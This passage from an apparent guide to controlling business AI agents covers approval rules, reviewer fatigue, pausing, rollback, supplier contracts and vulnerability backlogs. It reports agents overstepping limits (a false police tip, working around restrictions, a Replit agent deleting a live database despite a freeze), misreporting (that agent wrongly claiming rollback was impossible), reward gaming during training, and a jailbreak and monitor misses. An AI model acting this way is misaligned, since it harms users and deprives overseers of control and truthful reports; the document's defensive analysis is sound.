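A log can show why the manufacturer's agent overpaid a supplier by €600, but only after the money is gone. Stone's third control is meant to prevent or limit such losses by combining human approval with ways to pause the agent and reverse its actions.

### Deciding which actions need a person

A company can sort its agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether the company could undo it. It can then let the agent act on its own, have it notify someone afterwards, make it wait for approval, or forbid the action.

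Anthropic has graded the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent, on a single scale from 0 to 10 that combines harm and reversibility. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A company deciding what needs approval should consider harm and reversibility separately, because they often diverge. Nobody can unsend an email that asks a supplier for a missing order number, but an unnecessary one does little harm. A clerk can correct a wrong bank account in the supplier file within seconds, but any payments made in the meantime will have gone to the wrong account.

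For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely result | Can the manufacturer undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up an order | Very little | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Email a supplier about a missing order number | A puzzled supplier | No | Automatic, with notice afterwards |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to €5,000 | A loss of €5,000 | Only with the recipient's help | Automatic, with notice afterwards |
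| Pay more than €5,000 | A much larger loss | Only with the recipient's help | Approval beforehand |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a thief | The entry, but not the payments | Prohibited |
| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown | Approval beforehand |

The payments of up to €5,000 are hard to reverse, but the manufacturer accepts the risk of a limited loss so that nobody has to check several hundred invoices a week.

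It makes sense to prohibit actions that the agent never needs to take, because an approver might approve a bad request. Claude Code's automatic checker is similarly designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to change modes or run the command personally. At the manufacturer, an employee would phone the supplier on a number already on file and then change the bank details herself.

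### Actions that nobody thought to forbid

The table's last row is there because nobody can list everything an agent might do. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data or on their own web tools. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

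In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

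Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the test software had required approval for every unlisted action, a person would have seen the form before it went to the police.

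Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is therefore risky to assume that an agent will stop trying after a person rejects its request. If the head of accounts rejects a payment of €6,000, a persistent agent might request two payments of €3,000, which need no approval. A rule of one payment per order would stop only the second payment. After a rejection, the control plane should block the order until a person releases it.

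To fix its own tests, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations rather than relying on approvals. Access was to stay off until the company could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That is sensible for a test, but an invoice agent cannot do its job without a connection to the bank.

### The cost of review

Suppose a larger company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, and its rules require a person to review 5% of them. At three minutes each, those 100 reviews take five hours. Reviewing all 2,000 actions would take 100 hours, or the full working day of more than twelve people. In general, if agents take *N* actions a day and a share *f* of them needs a review lasting *t* minutes, the reviews take *N* × *f* × *t* / 60 hours a day.

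Approval would take little staff time if companies required it only for irreversible actions and those were rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the larger company would have 16 requests a day, or 48 minutes of work. However, Claude made the classifications, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The invoice agent typically reads an invoice, looks up the order and requests a payment, so about a third of its actions are hard to reverse.

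Companies can also have reviewers spend less time on each request. At 20 seconds each, the 100 requests take 33 minutes instead of five hours, but a reviewer can hardly compare an invoice, an order and an account number in 20 seconds.

Requiring human approval can also delay work. An agent that runs overnight may stop at its first request and do nothing until someone arrives in the morning.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

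People often accept a computer's advice even when they have the skill to see that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

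Those radiologists had to record a judgement, whereas a person who approves an agent's action only has to click. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

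Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The larger company's reviewer would reach her fiftieth request halfway through the day.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to only 943.

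The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let its agents run longer. It did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Gusto, one of its customers, had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these limitations to explain.

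In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. The experiment makes carelessness the likelier explanation for this high rate. The rate alone would not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer might also approve 97% of them.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking before running shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

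People seem to approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Newcomers interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

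That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting had little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The extra interruptions may have improved the work without preventing much harm. Watching an agent as it works is also more practical for a programmer at her desk than for a company whose agents process invoices overnight.

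A rough calculation suggests that a tired reviewer may stop few of an agent's mistakes. Suppose four of the larger company's 2,000 daily actions are seriously wrong, and its rules send three of the four for approval. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad requests would stop about two of the 20 mistakes made in a five-day week. The other 18 would go through, even though she spent 25 hours reviewing requests. Real business errors might be harder to spot than the experiment's dangerous commands, because a missing credit note leaves nothing suspicious on the screen.

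### Making approval work better

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They must reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention when a decision is infrequent and they can see its purpose.

The manufacturer could therefore show the head of accounts one page for each large payment, with the invoice, the order and the account number side by side and any differences marked. As with the log, the control plane should build that page, not the agent.

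The manufacturer could also test its approvers by occasionally adding a fake invoice to the queue, with the payment system set to reject it even if they approve it. An approver who catches 18 out of 20 is a useful control, but one who catches only three wastes time and gives the company false confidence.

An automated check could review every action first and leave only doubtful cases to people. Claude Code's auto mode partly works this way, because it returns to manual approvals after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work, the classifier initially missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic reduced this to 7% after studying some of them.

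Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own experiment unless people review much more carefully when they see few requests and know that each one matters. They may well do so, but the experiment did not test this.

### Pausing an agent and revoking its access

The control plane pauses the invoice agent by no longer forwarding its requests and saving its place in the task. If the agent's software keeps running despite the pause, the manufacturer can revoke the agent's credentials so that the payment system and the database refuse its requests. Helper agents may have their own tokens, which the manufacturer must also revoke.

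A badly timed pause can make an agent repeat an action. Suppose the agent sends €4,200 to the supplier but is paused before it marks the invoice as paid. When it resumes, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays again. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, which the payment system accepts only once.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called in October for an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorised person "pause or shut down a model mid-task". *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the brake was part of one of seven principles he set out in an article on X. Nadella wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and to keep the controls outside the model. For the invoice agent, that favours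 a brake in the payment system over an instruction telling the model to stop when asked. Microsoft would gain from the idea because it sells software for managing AI agents, but the reasoning still holds.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop models in its own research. The system is connected to every research job that runs a model, including training and evaluation, and it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails, so its failure cannot leave models running unsupervised.

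The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. In that time, an invoice agent that sent €5,000 every five seconds would send another €35,000, so the manufacturer would still need a cap on total payments. Noticing the problem before that can take far longer. Anthropic could have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 in half a minute, but it did not tell the police about the false tip for almost twelve weeks.

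OpenAI's customers do not automatically get an equivalent way to stop an agent. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, its monitoring can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer's software sends requests in a way that lets OpenAI recognise them as part of the same conversation. With some other requests, the customer can receive an alert but the agent carries on. The monitoring does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces at all. A customer that sets up alerts may therefore wrongly assume that the agent will also be stopped.

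A less drastic option is to pause the agent and let a person decide whether it should continue. OpenAI has described a monitor for long tasks that checks all the work so far, not just the latest action, for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore does little harm, although a user who sees many may start to dismiss them as quickly as permission requests.

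### Undoing what an agent has done

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview itself in February, after the model started to show signs of gaming its reward during training. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the training tasks, because the model might otherwise have learned the behaviour again.

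A rollback can also recover a company's data, as Jason Lemkin found in July 2025. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the programming service Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him a rollback would not work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data.

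Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected the data more reliably than the freeze, which was only an instruction. A company should also practise restoring its data before it needs to, and should not rely on the agent that did the damage to say what can be recovered.

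Even a successful rollback can undo legitimate work. If the manufacturer restores Monday's supplier file on Wednesday, it loses all the legitimate changes made since Monday, and a clerk has to enter them again.

It also cannot undo anything outside the company's own systems. If the agent pays a thief at 10:42 and the manufacturer restores its accounts to 10:41, the record of the payment disappears but the money stays in the thief's bank. The agent might then find the invoice unpaid and pay it again. The manufacturer's bank can ask for the money back but may need the recipient's consent, and a thief will probably have moved the money by then. An email is just as hard to retrieve, because the recipient's server already has a copy.

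In these cases, a company can only take a new action to offset the old one. It can ask the honest supplier of steel brackets to refund the €600 or deduct it from the next invoice, and it can send a correction after a mistaken email.

The manufacturer can make many payments reversible by delaying them. If the agent queues its payments until 4 p.m., a clerk can check the day's list at 3 p.m. and cancel any that seem wrong. Suppliers who expect their money within 30 days will hardly notice, and the agent can keep working without waiting for approval. A ten-minute delay would also give someone time to cancel its emails.

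### Whether these controls would have stopped the leak

Requiring human approval of an agent's actions would not have kept the Discord group out of Mythos Preview, because its members already had access through a working account and reportedly asked for nothing a reviewer would have refused. A person could have approved each account before it opened Mythos, but that would have controlled permissions rather than an agent's actions.

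A fast way to stop the model's output would have helped only after somebody noticed the group. Anthropic also could not have undone the leak by rolling back its systems, because the group could keep copies of the answers it had received. This did not matter for simple websites, but if a member had obtained a working exploit from the model, closing the account would not have recovered it.

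## Checking suppliers and writing the contracts

The manufacturer can limit, log and pause its invoice agent, but the agent also depends on people and software at other companies. Stone's fourth control, supplier and model provenance, deals with those companies.

### The chain behind the invoice agent

The manufacturer chose its contractor and its model provider, and perhaps checked both before signing. It did not choose the companies on which those two rely. Suppose it also pays a scanning service to turn paper invoices into text. Its chains of suppliers might look like this:

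| Chain | What could go wrong at the far end |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer → contractor → freelance tester | A tester who has left keeps a working login |
| Manufacturer → contractor → open-source tool | Attackers alter the tool so that it copies API keys |
| Manufacturer → Anthropic → evaluation company → its workers | A worker lets outsiders use a model |
| Manufacturer → scanning service → another AI company | Invoices go to a model the manufacturer has never heard of |

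The third chain is roughly the one that failed in April. That failure would not have exposed the manufacturer's invoices, but the manufacturer could not have prevented it, because it had no contract with the evaluation company and no way to learn that company's name. The LiteLLM compromise, which led to the breach at Mercor, resembled the second chain.

If the manufacturer has ten direct suppliers and each relies on ten others, the manufacturer depends on up to 100 companies it has no contract with. The real number is usually lower because suppliers share cloud providers and tools, but then one failure can affect several suppliers at once. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner had built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet.

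Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of the data breaches in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. The third-party share was 60% higher than a year earlier, which implies a previous share of about 30%. It was 55% among small and medium-sized businesses and 61% among manufacturers.

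These figures cover more than contractors' accounts, since Verizon links the rise to reliance on outside software as well as services. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors rather than a random sample, so a change of contributors may explain part of the increase. Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so the April leak, in which outsiders used a model, might not qualify.

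Verizon also found that only 23% of third parties completely fixed missing or poorly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) in their cloud accounts. Third parties fixed half of these individual problems within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. The Discord group needed only two weeks, so if the manufacturer finds an account with excessive permissions at its contractor, it should block the account itself rather than wait for a repair.

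### Listing suppliers and testing their models

The manufacturer needs a list of every model, tool and subcontractor behind the agent. Its programmers can search the agent's code for model names and outside addresses, its accounts department can look for software subscriptions, and the contractor can name its subcontractors. Models inside bought products are the hardest to find. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, recommends asking suppliers which models they use, how they choose them and how they will announce a change.

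For each model, the list should give the exact version, the company that runs it, its known failures, where the data goes and how long anyone keeps it. A model's system card is the best public source for many of those failures. It describes the model's abilities and the developer's tests, including some that went badly. However, the developer chooses what to test and report, and no system card shows how a model handles this manufacturer's invoices.

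The manufacturer can fill that gap by running the model on 300 old invoices, including duplicates, credit notes and a few forgeries. If the model makes no serious mistakes, its true error rate on similar invoices is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on all 300. Even a 1% rate would mean about three bad payments a week. The manufacturer should keep the test set and rerun it whenever the model changes.

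### What a bill of materials shows a buyer

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. US and allied agencies updated their general guidance on these lists on 29 July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed additional contents for AI systems, setting out 50 elements in seven groups that cover the list itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

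For the invoice agent, the data-flow element would show that the scanning service sends invoices to another company's model. That model's lineage would show whether its developer had adapted it from an older model, whose weaknesses it might share. The software entries would let a programmer check within minutes whether the agent used a compromised version of LiteLLM. Without a list, the programmer might have to search every supplier's product or wait for each supplier to answer an email.

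The bill also has to describe the program that runs. A bill made from source code can miss anything added when programmers turn the code into a finished product. The G7 group therefore asks the bill's author to record the stage at which they made it.

Other entries are harder to check. The group recommends including a hash of the model's weights, which would change if anyone altered them. The manufacturer can calculate the hash of a downloadable model and compare it with the published one. But it never receives the weights of a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so it would have to trust any hash Anthropic supplied. Under the guidance, authors should mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the file.

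Developers of closed models usually withhold much of the remaining information, including the full contents of their training data. For instance, the G7 group suggests recording a model's size, but outsiders have only industry estimates for Mythos. The guidance is voluntary, so a buyer can ask for missing entries but cannot use it to compel an answer.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including how much an AI system can decide by itself, which would help a buyer judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out. The elements also do not include a list of the people and companies with access to a model, so even a complete bill of materials for Mythos Preview could have omitted the evaluation contractor whose account the Discord group used. The working group says that a bill of materials is not enough and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

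### Limiting a supplier's access and preparing for its departure

The contractor can test most of the invoice agent's functions with fake invoices and a copy of the payment system that cannot send money. When the contractor's staff need the real records, each person should have a named account that expires no later than the contract. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary on Verizon's findings from the security non-profit CIS, recommends multifactor authentication, removing inactive accounts and putting security practices into vendor contracts.

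The manufacturer can test these limits by asking the contractor every month who is working on the project. If the contractor names eight people and the manufacturer finds eleven accounts, it should close the extra three and ask why they were still open.

The manufacturer also needs to be able to run the agent after the contractor leaves, so it should already have the code, instructions, test invoices and logs, and a list of every credential the contractor created. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity and fees under its account. If a former tester used a forgotten API key for a private project, the manufacturer would owe Anthropic the money.

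### What to put in the contracts

The manufacturer can negotiate with its contractor, but it probably has to accept Anthropic's standard terms. These are mainly the commercial terms and the *Data Processing Addendum*, which covers the handling of customers' data. The table compares them with what the manufacturer might ask of its contractor.

| Subject | Anthropic's standard terms | A possible term for the contractor |
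|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Notice within 48 hours of learning of a breach of the customer's personal data | Notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse of an account or key |
| Subcontractors | Notice of new ones that handle the customer's personal data, with 15 days to object | Written approval of anyone who can reach the manufacturer's systems |
| Audits | Outside auditors' reports, or an audit at the customer's expense, normally no more than once a year | Inspection of accounts and access settings at short notice |
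| Changes | 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms | 30 days' notice of a new model version, with time to test it |
| Liability | Generally up to the fees paid in the previous 12 months | A higher limit, backed by insurance |
| Exit | Return of data on request, and deletion, within 30 days, with some exceptions | Handover of code and logs, and closure of every account on the last day |

The definitions in Anthropic's addendum matter more than the 48 hours. The addendum defines a security breach as one that affects personal data submitted by or for the customer, and a subprocessor as a company that Anthropic engages to process such data. The April leak, as reported, would therefore not have obliged Anthropic to notify its ordinary customers. An evaluation company that never handles customers' data also does not belong on the list of subprocessors, so the manufacturer would not have learned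 of the contractor by reading it.

Anthropic's addendum promises least-privilege access, device checks and prompt removal of access when someone leaves, but these promises cover its own personnel and the systems that hold customers' data. A contractor's worker could misuse an evaluation account without Anthropic breaking any of these promises.

The limit on liability is also low compared with the possible loss. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $6 million this year, up from $4.99 million, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). If the manufacturer pays Anthropic $30,000 a year, it could generally recover no more than $30,000, or 0.5% of that average. The terms also exclude lost profits and lost data. The limit does not apply to Anthropic's promise to defend customers against claims that their authorised use of its services infringes somebody's intellectual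 property, but that promise would not help the manufacturer recover an invoice paid to a thief.

### What contract terms could have changed in April

The relevant contract in the April leak was between Anthropic and its evaluation contractor. Nobody has published it, so it may already have contained all of these terms.

A deadline for reporting breaches would probably have made little difference. Such a deadline runs from when the contractor learns of the breach, and there is no public sign that it knew before the journalists did. A duty to tell Anthropic whenever a worker left or changed projects would have been more useful, because the contractor would have known about those changes without detecting any misuse.

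Audit rights offered a better chance of finding excessive access. If Anthropic had compared the contractor's accounts with the contractor's current assignments before 7 April, it might have found an account that could open too many models. But if Anthropic had set those permissions itself, it could have checked them without any contractual right.

If the worker had already left, a clause requiring the contractor to close accounts on a worker's last day could have ended the access before Mythos appeared, provided the contractor complied. Requiring approval of subcontractors would have mattered only if the worker was employed through one, which no account suggests. Advance notice of the new model might have prompted the contractor to review its accounts, but more people would also have known what Anthropic was about to release.

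The threat of damages might have made the contractor more careful, but it would have done little to deter the worker, who was already risking their job. Anthropic would also have struggled to put a price on the unauthorised use of a model to make simple websites.

None of these terms could have blocked a request. The server that responded to the Discord group checked a credential, and it would have responded the same way under any contract. A contract can require a supplier to set up a control, give the customer a right to inspect it and determine who pays if it fails, but somebody still has to set the permission and close the account.

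### Customers who cannot negotiate

A small company can accept Anthropic's commercial terms simply by starting to use the service. Anthropic may then change them on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. Customers of Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, get more certainty under a version of the terms in which Anthropic attaches the rules for specific services to the order, as they stand on the order's start date. Banks can also cite outsourcing laws when they ask suppliers for audit rights, but the manufacturer has no such laws to cite.

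The manufacturer can still use the documents Anthropic offers to anyone who asks: outside auditors' reports and a summary of its latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems. Reading them costs far less than an audit, but the manufacturer has to check whether they cover contractors.

The manufacturer has more influence over its contractor, which may badly want the business. But a small contractor that promises to pay €2 million in damages may go bankrupt before paying, so proof of insurance protects the manufacturer better than a high figure in the contract.

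The customer's strongest right under Anthropic's standard terms is to leave at any time, without the 30 days' notice that Anthropic normally has to give. That right is of little use to a company whose agent works with only one model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through no fault in their own systems. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because of a letter from the US government that gave no details of the security concern. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June (11:21 p.m. in Berlin), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

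Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. Even a months-long review of Anthropic's security might not have helped a customer predict any of this.

Customers had no remedy under the contract either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service for regulatory reasons. Anthropic's terms allow this when the company reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and they exclude liability for the consequences. They also allow suspension when one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts off something the service needs, so a problem at a vendor can leave the customer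 without a model or compensation. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, lists the terms as dated 17 June 2025, almost a year before Fable's release.

Few companies suffered much, because Fable had been available for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) overstates the damage when it describes Asian and European businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days. But if the same order had come a year after the release, many more agents would have depended on the model.

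### What a customer needed to keep working

If the manufacturer had moved its invoice agent to Fable 5 on release day, the agent's requests would have started to fail late on Friday night. The software should then queue unfinished invoices and alert someone, rather than send them to whichever model is still available.

On Saturday, the manufacturer would need to know what else had stopped. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, recommends ranking affected processes by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model. The invoice agent would rank high because it acts alone and its payments are hard to recover. If the scanning service also used Fable, switching the agent to another model would not be enough.

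The easiest replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. If the manufacturer had already run its 300 test invoices through Opus, it could have switched that weekend. Gartner advised customers to choose the replacement for each task themselves rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback, because another model may use tools differently or give worse answers.

To switch models quickly, a company also needs code that doesn't name the model in dozens of places. Forrester recommends putting a layer of software between a company's programs and its models, so that the company can redirect requests from one place. LiteLLM is one such tool, and its compromise shows that attackers can target this layer too.

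For some tasks, no other model may be good enough, so people would have to take over. At six minutes per invoice, a clerk would need 30 hours a week to process the manufacturer's 300 weekly invoices. The manufacturer could also have waited, since many suppliers allow 30 days for payment and service returned on 1 July. But about 800 invoices would have built up by then, and on 12 June nobody could tell the manufacturer how long the suspension would last.

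Buying the same model through a second company would not have helped. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer for Fable to return than customers of Anthropic's own platforms. In the restored service, a new classifier sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, and some users complained of worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The manufacturer should therefore have repeated its tests before switching back.

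A model from another provider would give better protection if a future order covered all of Anthropic's products. McCann quotes Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, who advises companies to provide for a second model in the contract. The manufacturer could require its contractor to keep the agent working with two models and to demonstrate switching between them twice a year. However, a second American provider is subject to the same government. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

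Forrester warns that a European or Chinese provider would also be subject to export controls and government influence. It also suggests that companies explore running models on their own computers. Anthropic could not remotely switch off a copy that the manufacturer had already downloaded, even in response to a government letter, but the manufacturer would have to secure and maintain that copy. An older or smaller model might be enough to read invoices, even if it could not replace Fable for difficult programming.

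## Finding software flaws faster than companies can fix them

Mythos also creates work for companies even when only authorised people use it, because it finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Richard Marcus, chief information security officer of Optro, wrote about this problem in *Mythos shows why AI governance must catch up*, an opinion article published by TechRadar on 2 July 2026. He argues that the bottleneck in security is moving from finding weaknesses to deciding which ones matter, and then to fixing them. A security team can't make those decisions alone, because a repair may interrupt other departments' work or depend on a supplier. Marcus expects large technology companies to manage, but is more worried about smaller ones, which face the same large volume of findings with few specialists.

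He also writes that "unknown risk is still accepted risk". Suppose the manufacturer's website for suppliers has had a flaw since 2019. A thief could have used it at any time, so the manufacturer has carried the risk for seven years without knowing. "Accepted" is a stretch, because accepting a risk normally means knowing about it and deciding to live with it. The phrase fits better once a scan has found the flaw. The manufacturer can then fix it, monitor it, transfer the risk to, for example, an insurer, or knowingly accept it. If the report sits unread in a list of 500, the manufacturer has accepted the risk by default.

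Marcus offers little evidence that software flaws are being found faster than companies can fix them. His only figures come from a survey he does not name, in which 34% of leaders said their main concern was employees entering sensitive data into AI systems, which is a different problem. Project Glasswing provides a better test because Anthropic publishes counts for most of the stages between finding a flaw and fixing it.

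### One flaw from discovery to repair

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. Such libraries check a website's certificate, a digital proof of the site's identity. The model built an exploit that forged certificates, so an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

A discovery like this starts as a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Anthropic usually sends it for validation to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it and reassesses how serious it is. Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Most candidates are still waiting for this review.

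The next task is ranking the flaws, which takes expertise. Górny (2026), who packages software for Gentoo, a version of Linux, explains why in *The next circle of security hell*. He sees many reports of bugs that only make a program slow. Whether such a bug is a vulnerability depends on how people use the program. By the time a maintainer has worked that out, the bug may already have a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known flaws, and an absurdly high severity score. Users' security scanners then flag the program until the maintainer changes something.

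Someone also has to take responsibility for fixing the flaw, and in an open-source project that person is often a volunteer. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. After receiving a report, maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw.

Devices that contain the library remain vulnerable until they are updated, even after the repaired version is released. If the manufacturer's payment terminal uses wolfSSL, the terminal's maker has to build the new version into an update. The manufacturer must then test the update and install it at a time when payments can stop. The flaw can easily go unfixed for months if the IT department thinks the contractor installs such updates and the contractor thinks the terminal's maker does. A bill of materials would show that the terminal contains wolfSSL, but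 not who is responsible for updating it.

Programmers sometimes fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version that customers install, a problem Bressers (2026) discusses in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. A company could install every update and still have the flaw. Bressers notes that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which presumably helps attackers too.

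Waiting to patch flaws has also become more dangerous. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit*, describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web software. Minutes after Madhavapeddy opened a public proposal to fix it, he saw somebody probing his web server for that flaw. He then found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the bug. The convention is to withhold a flaw's details for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch, but this protects users much less if attackers no longer need the details.

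### A backlog of 3,600 flaws

If a company's scans produce 500 valid findings a month and its programmers fix 200, the backlog grows by 300 a month, or 3,600 in a year. The company would have to fix 500 a month to stop the growth, and 800 a month to also clear the 3,600 over the following year. In general, with *f* findings and *r* fixes a month, a backlog that starts at *B* reaches *B* + (*f* − *r*) × *t* after *t* months.

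Better ranking changes which flaws remain, but the total backlog after a year is still 3,600. If 50 of the 500 monthly findings are serious and the programmers choose at random, they fix about 20 of those 50 each month, which leaves 360 serious flaws after a year. If they fix the serious ones first, they finish all 50 each month and still have time for 150 others.

Ranking flaws isn't enough when there are more serious ones than the company can fix. With 250 serious findings a month, even a perfect ranking leaves 600 of them unfixed after a year. It also leaves thousands of supposedly minor flaws unfixed, and Mythos Preview is good at combining minor flaws into a complete attack.

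Validation can shorten the list of findings, but it takes time. If 200 of the 500 findings had turned out to be false or duplicates, the backlog would have grown by only 100 a month. At an hour each, checking all 500 each month would occupy about three people full-time, and they may be the same people who write the fixes.

### What Glasswing's numbers count

The best-known figure from Project Glasswing is the "more than ten thousand" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that its roughly 50 initial partners had found in their own software. Anthropic published the figure on 22 May and repeated it on 2 June. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say who had rated the vulnerabilities' severity or how many the partners had fixed, so the figure supports Marcus's claim about fast discovery but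 does not show a backlog.

The public record of repairs comes from a separate project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings that a firm has tried to confirm |
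| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws that the project has fixed, whether or not users have installed the fix |

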